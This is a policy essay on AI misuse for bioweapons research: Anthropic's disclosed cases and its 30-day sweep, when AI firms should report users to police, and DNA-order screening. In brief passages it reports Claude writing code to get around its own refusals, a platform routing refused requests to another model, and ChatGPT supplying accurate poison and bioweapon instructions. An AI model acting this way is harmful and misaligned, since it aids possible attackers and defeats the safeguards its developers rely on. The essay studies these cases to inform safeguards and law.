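A signal helps identify weapon makers only if they are more likely than other people to show it. Everyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to get around the regional controls, whether she is developing a vaccine or a weapon. Within that group, a hidden location shows that a user broke Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't change the probability that she is developing a weapon.

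Deliberate vagueness about a toxin is better evidence because nobody needs it to gain access. Suppose 60 percent of weapon scientists would ask for it, compared with 20 percent of other scientists in state programs. The request would then triple the odds that a scientist works on weapons, and three independent signals of that strength would raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 37. That would justify a closer look at the account, but the scientist would still almost certainly not be a weapon scientist. If a single secretive employer accounted for all three signals, the odds would be lower.

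Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who paid for the work, and whether the country has an active weapons program. Very little of this appears in a chatbot conversation, and governments know much more about some of it than AI companies do. Gathering it also means building a file on a named scientist, which is more intrusive than reading one grant application. A company should gather it only when the biology itself is alarming, as it was in the chikungunya and bird flu cases.

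Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who read the report before its release, was much less hesitant, telling Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic's evidence does not establish that. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that the company had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use Claude for nefarious ends.

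Weber's policy argument is better than his description of the cases. He argues that researchers in Russia, China and North Korea should not have access to such capable models because those states still develop prohibited biological weapons. This argument does not require proof about any individual. If he is wrong about a particular scientist, she loses a useful tool, which harms her much less than being accused of making weapons would. Denying service to a state's researchers therefore requires less proof than accusing one of them, as long as nobody later treats the denial as an accusation.

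### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. As Gounder points out, the company did not identify the projects or say how many had that potential.

McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, soon described all of the roughly 35 efforts as potentially concerning, including those of scientists whom the search had cleared. Nobody could identify the scientists from the article, so the mistake probably harmed no one directly. But it shows how easily people whom a search has cleared can become suspects when someone repeats the total without explaining it.

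Unlike the chikungunya investigation, which began with a dangerous request and led to an institution, the sweep began with institutions and then moved on to what their scientists were doing. Whether the sweep served the same purpose as catching weapon makers is debatable.

Supporters of the sweep can point out that states have run the largest biological weapons programs, and that Anthropic's classifier was not designed to stop experts in such programs. The venom and toxin projects went largely unimpeded. If expert misuse cannot be detected from content, looking at the institutions most likely to be involved is a reasonable alternative. This selective screening also exposes far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations about biology. If even one of the 35 efforts belonged to a weapons program, the sweep would have been right about 3 percent of the time, over 30 times the rate for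 single flags in the earlier example of an AI service with ten attackers. Finding mostly harmless work may only mean that the search was conducted honestly, and the users had no right to be on the service.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that Anthropic selected these people by their employer, before it knew whether they had asked anything dangerous. Since most of the work was ordinary, the search mainly revealed what scientists in rival states were working on. Anthropic evidently values that information. It writes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets containing "valuable defensive information", and that early insight into their activities and priorities creates an opportunity for "advocacy, policy action, and (in the most extreme cases) law enforcement action". Only the law enforcement action resembles catching a weapon maker. The rest is closer to intelligence gathering,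 which governments normally do under laws that at least nominally limit it. A company that can sort users by employer to look for dangerous biology can use the same method to learn about a rival country's work on batteries or computer chips.

The search can be defended as part of the original purpose, but any wider use of its results needs its own justification. If Anthropic deleted what it had gathered about the harmless projects and told nobody about them, the sweep was a targeted search for misuse that intruded on people's privacy. If it kept the material to follow a rival state's research, or gave it to a government for that reason, that was mission creep. The company should publish how it chose the institutions, how many people's conversations its staff read, and what it did with the records of harmless research. It could do this without naming a scientist or a country.

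The benefit is also unknown. Anthropic has not reported that any of the roughly 35 efforts was part of a weapons program, so the 3 percent is hypothetical. Without a figure for how many projects needed further action, outsiders cannot judge whether the sweep was proportionate.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

If Anthropic had published the names it withheld, other people could also have tested its account. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that the company says things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. He also mentions the accusation that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are.

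Anthropic had interests at stake. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published the report two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. It had also spent the summer arguing with customers about whether it needed to store their conversations, and in the report it concluded that some storage is necessary.

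Still, a company that cared only about its image would have left out much of this. Anthropic disclosed that the platform's operator returned within days, that Claude wrote code to get around its refusals, and that most of what the sweep found was harmless. It had disclosed a worse problem in August, when its own risk report revealed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. That disclosure is a reason to think Anthropic is fairly honest about its failures, but also a reason not to rely on its assurances, because the company had misjudged its own safeguards and outsiders had no way to notice.

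David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises Anthropic for giving the debate real evidence instead of hypotheticals. In the organization's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. That seems right, but he is too generous in treating the cases as examples of misuse that Anthropic detected and disrupted. The cases are good evidence that scientists in unsupported countries use Claude for work with dangerous potential, but only weak evidence that any of them wanted a weapon. The chikungunya case is also evidence that a ban may disrupt very little.

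Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, saw the report before publication, but reading a company's account is different from checking the records behind it. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could use those records to confirm, without exposing the scientists, what they asked for, what the classifier blocked, and whether their affiliations were real.

No law obliges Anthropic to allow this. Gounder notes that no American law required it to build the classifier or publish the report. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and disclosing them. But he called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and worse news that no US policy requires anyone to evaluate advanced models for biological risks that threaten national security. One careful company gives limited protection if its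 competitors can be less careful. For example, when Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya platform sent it to another company's model, and Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered. Rules for the whole industry would help, and they could also set limits on searches like the 30-day sweep, which Anthropic designed and carried out on its own authority.

### Whether the cases support Anthropic's conclusions

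Anthropic concludes that to provide safe access to advanced biology, companies need information about accounts and institutions to establish that users are legitimate, and need to retain some data to detect misuse. It also concludes that they should offer the most sensitive capabilities through trusted access programs.

The cases most strongly support the use of account information. In the orthopoxvirus case, a random email address and a set of shared proxies marked the account as suspect, and software can detect both without anyone reading a conversation. Such checks should come before any review of content. They are good at finding resellers and people in unsupported countries, but they cannot tell a weapon maker from a student who bought cheap access, so they justify only asking for verification or closing an account.

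The evidence on retention is mixed. The chikungunya platform's ZDR service hid its users' requests, but Anthropic could see the developers' activity because they also used Claude through accounts outside that service. The bird flu project took weeks and thousands of messages, so stored history probably made it easier to understand. But the classifier caught the chikungunya application from the request itself, and a reseller's customer produced the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The researcher in the toxin case wrote a progress report every three months, so a 30-day log would have contained one at most. Anthropic did not say which projects it would have missed without stored conversations. Until it does, the cases support keeping an account's conversations after a serious flag more strongly than keeping everyone's from the start.

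The venom and toxin cases show that a classifier cannot separate drug research from weapons research when both use the same molecules and methods, which supports the case for trusted access. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was already keeping protein design out of general access in its most capable model.

But the Biopreparat comparison also raises a problem for trusted access. Most of the Soviet scientists would have passed an identity check and honestly said that their research was defensive, so vetting them individually would not have revealed the program's purpose. A trusted access program that aims to keep out state weapon projects therefore has to examine the institution, who funds it and who will receive the results. This is harder than checking a passport and a university email address, and it favors scientists in countries whose institutions are open to inspection. It would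 also have made little difference in the case of the bird flu researcher, who was using models too weak for anyone to consider restricting.

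## When a company should report a user to the authorities

Anthropic told government authorities about the platform in the chikungunya case, but OpenAI reportedly told nobody about a larger group of users whose questions sounded more dangerous. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. Their questions covered ricin, spreading pathogens through the air and making measles resistant to vaccines, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). ChatGPT answered some of them. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Journal's account that a high school student could have followed the instructions and that experts later judged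 some of them "deadly accurate".

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. Apparently none of these users met that standard.

OpenAI was probably right not to report most of these users, because far more people ask about poisons than use them. The more serious failure was that the model answered. A user who was refused has gained little, but one who received accurate instructions can still follow them after being suspended. A company should therefore be more willing to report someone who obtained dangerous help than someone who only asked for it. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's executives had also told staff that the models should not refuse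 too often, so as not to block health researchers. That choice is defensible, but a company that blocks less will have more cases to consider reporting.

### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's referral rule

The best-documented decision not to report a user concerned guns rather than biology. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account but did not report her to the authorities. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

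O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before contacting the police. Christian reports in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* that some employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The shooter got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

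O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts helped with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer.

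Her assurance is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because she already knew how the case had ended. Looser criteria will always catch more of the people who later kill. To make the case for its new criteria, OpenAI would also need to disclose how many other accounts flagged in 2025 it would have referred to the police under them, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI could reasonably recheck accounts that its reviewers had already found serious. But most automatic flags are false, so having people read all the flagged messages would expose many innocent users.

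The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposed a broader duty to report, arguing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that the government should require companies to disclose how they make these decisions. So far they have disclosed little. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk" but says the criteria are flexible, so outsiders can't predict which conversations will qualify. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals for possible violence between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

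Anthropic publishes even less about its standard for reporting users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two police referrals by the company within six weeks in late 2026 and finds no published threshold for either.

### What American law allows

No federal law requires an AI company to report a user who asks how to make a weapon. Whether the company may report the user depends mainly on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, which restricts what providers can disclose about their users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) describes the main exceptions. A company may disclose a conversation if the user has consented. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, although critics often question whether that is enough. A company may also disclose a conversation without a court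 order if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

The emergency exception suits a threatened shooting better than a biological weapon project. Someone who needs six more months to produce a virus is not an immediate danger to any particular person. If a company waits until the exception clearly applies, the user may already have finished asking questions. The company can rely on users' consent instead, but their protection then depends on terms of service that few of them read. Congress could resolve this by adding an exception for credible preparations to make a biological weapon, with limits on how much a company may disclose.

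The police can also approach the company first. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of those 10 cases. It makes far more referrals on its own initiative, so its internal standard for referrals matters more to users than its response to emergency requests.

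Constitutional protection is stronger when the government demands the data. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. Later rulings narrowed this rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needed a warrant to get the contents of a man's emails from his internet provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location records covering a week or more.

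De Mello Barreto identifies three questions that courts have taken from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them. Chatbot conversations may be more revealing than a list of places someone has been, since people discuss their private thoughts directly. They are also easier to avoid, though less so as AI becomes part of ordinary software. Courts may therefore require police to get a warrant before demanding stored conversations. But a warrant requirement would not stop a company from volunteering them, so as users gain protection against police demands, their privacy depends more on the company's restraint.

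### Reporting without a duty to search

American law already requires online companies to report material showing child sexual abuse when they find it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to the police. The law does not require companies to look for such material.

The law doesn't require companies to search, which helps it survive constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so evidence that a private company finds on its own initiative is generally admissible. If the government orders or strongly encourages the search, a court may treat the company as its agent. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a defendant argued that the reporting duty had turned Yahoo and Facebook into government agents. The appeals court disagreed because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching",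 and the companies were free not to search.

A law ordering AI companies to scan every conversation for biological weapons would lack this defense. The government would be requiring a search of millions of people it had no reason to suspect, and judges might exclude the evidence from a trial even if the scan had found a real attacker. A law that only required automatic blocking might be safer, because the government would learn nothing about the user, but no court has settled that question.

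Human review before a referral can matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. The appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open the attachments. An AI company that forwarded conversations based only on a classifier might create a similar problem for prosecutors and report many innocent people.

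If a company has to report only what it finds, it may prefer to find less. De Mello Barreto notes that WhatsApp's encryption prevents its owner, Meta, from detecting abuse images there, and that AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' devices. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already limits what the company can learn about a business customer to a category and a severity, which would rarely be enough for a useful report. Its purpose is privacy, but a company worried about liability would have another reason to adopt such a system.

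Lawsuits can also discourage companies from screening conversations. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI, and British Columbia's government filed its own in September. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer points out that a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that doesn't. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has yet held an AI company to a duty to warn the police.

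The nearest precedent is a duty that California courts placed on psychotherapists in the 1970s. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on December 7 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a therapist's duty to act on a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person". Even if courts extended that duty to chatbots, it would fit biological weapons badly, because someone planning to start an epidemic may have no particular victim in mind.

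### What happened when banks had to report suspicion

Banks have far more experience of reporting their customers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records of customers and transactions and report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the government still needed legal process to see the banks' records. But the court did not decide whether reports of domestic transactions violated depositors' Fourth Amendment rights, because the depositors who sued had not shown that the rule affected them. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because a person's spending can reveal their associations and beliefs.

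In 1996 the government introduced the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file when it has reason to suspect a crime above a certain value. Banks filed about 81,000 in 1997. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions of all kinds filed 4.6 million. Part of the increase came from extending the duty to casinos, money transmitters and other businesses, but banks also had a strong incentive to report more, because they can face heavy fines for missing a criminal and the law protects them from being sued over a report.

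The economist Előd Takáts analyzed this incentive in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". In his model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports are useful because they point investigators to the most suspicious transactions. As fines for failing to report rise, the bank reports weaker suspicions. Eventually investigators cannot tell which reports matter, so they catch fewer criminals when fines are raised further.

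The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a missed attacker would cost a company $100 million in damages and a report would cost it $500 in staff time. The company would then save money by reporting anyone whose chance of being an attacker exceeds 1 in 200,000. In the earlier example of an AI service with ten attackers, a user flagged once had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being one, so the company would report all 10,000 flagged users. If it also had to pay $200,000 for each innocent person it reported, its threshold would rise to about 1 in 500. It would then stop reporting users flagged only once but still report those whom a second, independent check also flagged, nearly half of whom were real attackers.

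How much investigators use banks' reports is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The banks wanted lighter rules, and the 4 percent figure excludes investigators who searched the government's database without contacting a bank. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72 percent of investigators and other staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators may use the database even if nobody reads most of the reports in it.

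A large archive of reports is useful against money laundering because a report that looks worthless today may help trace a criminal's money years later. It would be much less useful against a planned biological attack, which the police have to stop before it happens. It would also invade innocent people's privacy more, because a chatbot conversation can reveal much more than a bank transfer.

Reports of child abuse material are less likely to be defensive, since software can match an image to one that investigators have already identified. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though it says that several reports may concern the same user or image. In the third quarter, it made about two referrals a day for possible violence. A match shows only that the material exists, but possessing it is usually a crime in itself. A question about a virus is usually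 legal, and what matters is what the user intends to do with the answer. A duty to report biological questions would therefore give AI companies the same problem that banks have in judging what is suspicious.

### Three thresholds for one user

A company could report every flagged query, report only credible plans, or report only when somebody is in imminent danger. A plan is credible here if the evidence suggests that the user intends serious harm and is taking steps toward it, even if nobody knows when the harm would occur.

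Suppose a man called Martin spends two weeks asking a chatbot about ricin, a poison found in castor beans. He asks about past murders and whether doctors would recognize the symptoms, and says he is writing a thriller. When the chatbot refuses to explain how to extract the poison, he rephrases the request four times. In another conversation he complains that a former business partner cheated him. Finally, he asks where to buy castor plants.

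| Threshold | When the company reports Martin | If he is a novelist | If he is planning a murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged query | After his first request for extraction instructions | The police may investigate him for doing research | The police hear early, but his name is one among thousands |
| Credible plan | When something connects the poison to his former partner | A reviewer reads his conversations but probably does not report him | The police may have days or weeks to act, if he reveals the connection |
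| Imminent danger | When he indicates that he has the poison and will use it soon | Nobody reports him | The police may have hours, or hear nothing in time |

Reporting every flagged query fails the proportionality test because, as the base-rate example shows, a single flag is too weak to justify a referral. Waiting for evidence of imminent danger best protects Martin's privacy if he is innocent, but if he is planning to kill people, the company would report him only if he revealed when he would act.

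The credible-plan threshold is the best of the three, though it leaves a hard decision. Each of Martin's actions has an innocent explanation, since novelists want accurate details, many people hold grudges, and gardeners grow castor plants. A reviewer should not report him yet. But if he asked which restaurant his former partner went to on Fridays, or how to hide the taste of something in food, the company should call the police even if he hadn't mentioned a date for an attack. If the chatbot had already given him accurate instructions, the reviewer should act on somewhat weaker evidence, because refusing further help would no longer slow him down.

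The case against waiting for imminent danger is even stronger for a contagious virus. The work could take months, and a user might need the AI model only in the early stages, so he might have stopped using it weeks before an attack was imminent. OpenAI's biology policy of June 2025 allowed it to notify the police "in egregious cases". This does not require imminence, but the company has not defined "egregious". It should publish a biology threshold that covers credible preparation, with invented examples of cases that do and do not meet it. Honest biologists would then know what to expect, without OpenAI revealing how its classifiers work.

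Who receives the report also matters, because a local police officer may not know whether a question about virus growth is alarming. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian officials reportedly discussed having national experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone called the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. For biology, a small expert body could receive the relevant conversation without the user's name and ask for the name only if it agreed that the plan was credible. This would be slower, so a company should call the police directly when someone is in immediate danger.

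### Notice, appeal and later use

A user will notice if OpenAI suspends her account. Under its *Transparency & content moderation* policy, the company "may" tell users why it acted and "may" reassess its decision if they appeal. In its April statement, OpenAI goes further and promises to review appeals. But neither document commits OpenAI to telling users that it has reported them to the police. American banks are not allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, so an innocent customer has no chance to correct it.

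Telling a user immediately that she has been reported would warn a real attacker to destroy the evidence, but the company could tell her later. American wiretap law generally requires notice to the target within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones it, and AI referrals could follow a similar rule. Once an investigation had closed, the company would tell the user what it had disclosed and let her appeal to somebody who had not made the original decision. If she won, the company would have to restore her account and also send a correction to every agency that had received the report, because the police might still have her name on file.

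A recent case in Brazil shows why the user needs a chance to answer. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer whom Brazilian authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had introduced an idea or whether he was responding to a fictional scenario. A company should disclose as little as possible but include both sides of the exchange it considers dangerous.

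A report may also give the police evidence of an unrelated crime. If Martin had mentioned buying illegal drugs, a report about ricin could have led to a drug charge. ECPA's emergency exception governs when a company may disclose a conversation, but not what the police can do with it later. WHO's guidelines on health data are meant to prevent this kind of reuse. De Mello Barreto suggests that a monitoring law could bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across another offense. He also suggests fixed deletion dates, independent oversight boards and a right for users to sue over improper access.

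An absolute bar on reporting other crimes would be hard to defend if reviewers looking for a weapon found evidence that a user was abusing a child. A narrow list of other serious offenses, like the one Singapore adopted for its contact-tracing data, would be more realistic, provided that only the legislature could extend it. Even then, conversations can become public through a lawsuit. A federal judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

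### Reporting laws by December 2026

The main American proposals concern incidents more than individual users. According to CybersecAsia, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, and the most serious ones to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Its scope includes biological threats. Congress should clarify whether a user's attempt to get instructions counts as an incident. If it does, the seven-day deadline could encourage companies to send names before they have finished checking them. A report about a model's weakness rarely needs to identify anyone.

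California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, so a suspicious conversation alone would not normally require a report.

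European law comes closer to a duty to report users. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The threat need not be imminent. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users, so the Act, much like American child-abuse law, requires companies to report what they learn without imposing a general duty to search for it. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and the European Commission should settle this before companies adopt different reporting thresholds across the EU.

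After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian federal ministers threatened to impose changes through privacy and online harms bills if OpenAI did not act, according to The Logic. British Columbia's attorney general was still pressing for a Criminal Code change in September, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and The Canadian Press reported in October that the company was contesting the order. Any new Canadian law requiring companies to report users should give a regulator clear power to inspect the companies' decisions, including decisions not to report.

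Legislators also need to decide how to treat companies' honest mistakes. If they penalize companies only for failing to report attackers, companies will over-report to protect themselves, as banks do. A better law would protect a company that followed a published threshold and recorded its reasons at the time, whether or not it reported the user. It would hold a company liable for ignoring strong evidence or carelessly reporting an innocent person.

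## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order learns about a project later than an AI company does, when a customer orders physical material, but it can still refuse to ship. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's first precautions to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. For two decades, suppliers decided for themselves whether to screen orders. In November 2026, the US government made verified screening a condition of federal research funding.

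### From order to shipment

To order a gene from the virus she is trying to weaken, the vaccine researcher uploads her contact details and the gene's sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for a nucleotide, or base. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes how members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, screen such orders. Software compares the sequence with lists of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins, using the kind of similarity search that biologists use every day. If it finds a match, a person reviews the order and may ask the customer for a statement about it.

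The reviewer must decide whether the gene is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many genes from a dangerous virus are harmless alone. Some suppliers call the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, who approves work with dangerous organisms. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may report the customer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes 2023 guidance that asks everyone involved in transferring a sequence of concern to keep records.

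The number of orders that reach a reviewer depends partly on the length of DNA that the software compares. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 American framework had suppliers check 200 nucleotides at a time, with a stricter rule due in October 2026. The policy that replaced it covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more. SecureDNA, a free screening system, looks for matches of 30 nucleotides. A shorter threshold misses fewer dangerous sequences, but a short piece of a dangerous virus is more likely to occur in a harmless relative.

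The best public figures on how often screening flags DNA come from SecureDNA's developers. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It flagged 0.91 percent, including 0.41 percent that it would have refused to a customer without authorization. Every gene it would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched. SecureDNA flagged none of the DNA that stored computer files, which was a useful control because it had no biological function.

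Baum and colleagues therefore describe the false alarm rate as negligible. They are right that the software rarely mistakes a harmless sequence for a dangerous one, but nearly all of these roughly 1,400 sequences had presumably gone to legitimate laboratories, so flagging them would still raise false alarms about the customers. Better software can more reliably identify a gene from a dangerous virus, but it can't determine whether the person ordering it makes vaccines.

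Baum and colleagues report that IGSC members spend considerable time on customer checks and that the relative cost of human review rises with volume, but they give no figure for either. As a rough illustration, a supplier of 100,000 genes with a flag rate of 0.91 percent would have 910 to review. If each review took half an hour and cost $50, the total would be $45,500, or about 46 cents per gene. At a flag rate of 5 percent, review would cost $2.50 per gene and delay more than five times as many customers.

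Current tests measure wrongful flags less well than missed hazards. NIST, the US standards institute, has run monthly tests since August 2025 with 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be hazardous, 200 are known to be harmless, and 600 are ungraded. A supplier that flags none of the 200 harmless sequences could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5 percent of harmless sequences in general (by a standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by 200). This is higher than the share of all sequences that SecureDNA flagged, so the test needs thousands of harmless sequences before it can be used to compare how much different systems burden researchers.

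### How SecureDNA hides an order

A supplier that uses an outside screening service normally has to send it the customer's sequence, which may be a trade secret. The service has a secret too. A complete hazard list would show an attacker which newly discovered threats scientists take seriously. SecureDNA compares the two without either side showing its own:

1. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into every overlapping piece of a fixed length. A gene of 1,000 letters contains 1,000 − 30 + 1 = 971 pieces of 30 letters. The software also translates the gene into short pieces of protein.
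2. It converts each piece into a number, M, with an irreversible hash like the one in DP-3T. This is not enough protection by itself, because a snoop could run the same calculation on every published gene and look for the same numbers.
3. The system therefore adds a secret key, k, which the supplier does not have. The supplier disguises M by raising it to a random power, b, and sends Mᵇ to a group of key servers. They raise it to the power k and return Mᵇᵏ. The supplier then removes b, which leaves Mᵏ. The key servers have never seen M, and the supplier has not learned k.
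4. The supplier sends Mᵏ to a database that holds the hazardous pieces in the same disguised form. If two values are equal, the pieces are identical. The database returns one of three results (accepted, alert or denied) with a signed and dated receipt.

No single server holds the whole key, because anyone who had it could work out both the orders and the hazards by trial and error. Baum and colleagues illustrate an arrangement in which five servers each hold a share and any three can do the calculation together. The service can continue if two servers fail, and to steal the key, a thief would have to break into three servers before the next key change.

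SecureDNA hides the researcher's order only from the screening service. The supplier still has to know the order to make the DNA. If nothing matches, the database operator learns the order's length and perhaps whether parts of it also appear in other customers' orders. If something matches, the operator learns which entry it matched.

The secrecy of the hazard list was mainly meant to protect future entries, since every hazard in the 2024 database was already public. It was also the less secure half of the design. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the database and key servers could not confirm which supplier they were communicating with. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used this to evade the query limits that protect the list. The developers adopted the reviewers'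 fix in version 1.1.0. They also told the reviewers that the list's secrecy was not very important, because most known hazards appear in public documents, and that they relied partly on monitoring not mentioned in their published description.

The flaw in SecureDNA's system was in how its parts identified one another, so sound mathematics did not prevent it. Outsiders found it because SecureDNA had published most of its code. The flaw is a reason for caution about systems that rely on cryptography for privacy, including the ones AI companies now offer.

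SecureDNA also lets the vaccine researcher avoid repeated questions. Her biosafety officer approves a list of organisms her laboratory may work with and signs a digital exemption token. When she attaches the token to an order, the database ignores matches to those organisms and notifies the head of her laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. Her institution learns more about her orders than it otherwise might, but each supplier no longer has to investigate her separately. Independent researchers would have to pay a commercial service for the approval.

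Baum and colleagues put the running cost of their prototype screening system at about $8,000 a year for 10 billion letters of DNA, and estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle several trillion. Cost is therefore not a good reason for a supplier to skip the automatic check, though it still has to pay people to review the matches.

### The Common Mechanism

The main free alternative is the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization based in Geneva. Suppliers install it on their own computers, so an order never leaves the company. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a paper on a safety screen for AI systems that design genetic changes, describes the Common Mechanism as implementing a common global baseline for screening. The tool uses statistical profiles of whole families of dangerous sequences, while SecureDNA looks for identical pieces, as Chaturvedi explains in a hackathon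 paper. The Common Mechanism can therefore recognize a related sequence that nobody has listed.

| | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison takes place | On shared servers, in disguised form | On the supplier's computers |
| Who can read an ordinary order | The supplier | The supplier |
| Who can read the hazard list | By design, only the scientists who contribute to it | Anyone who downloads the software |
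| What counts as a match | Identical short pieces of known hazards or predicted variants | Similarity to a family of dangerous sequences |
| Evidence that screening took place | A signed and dated receipt | The supplier's own records |

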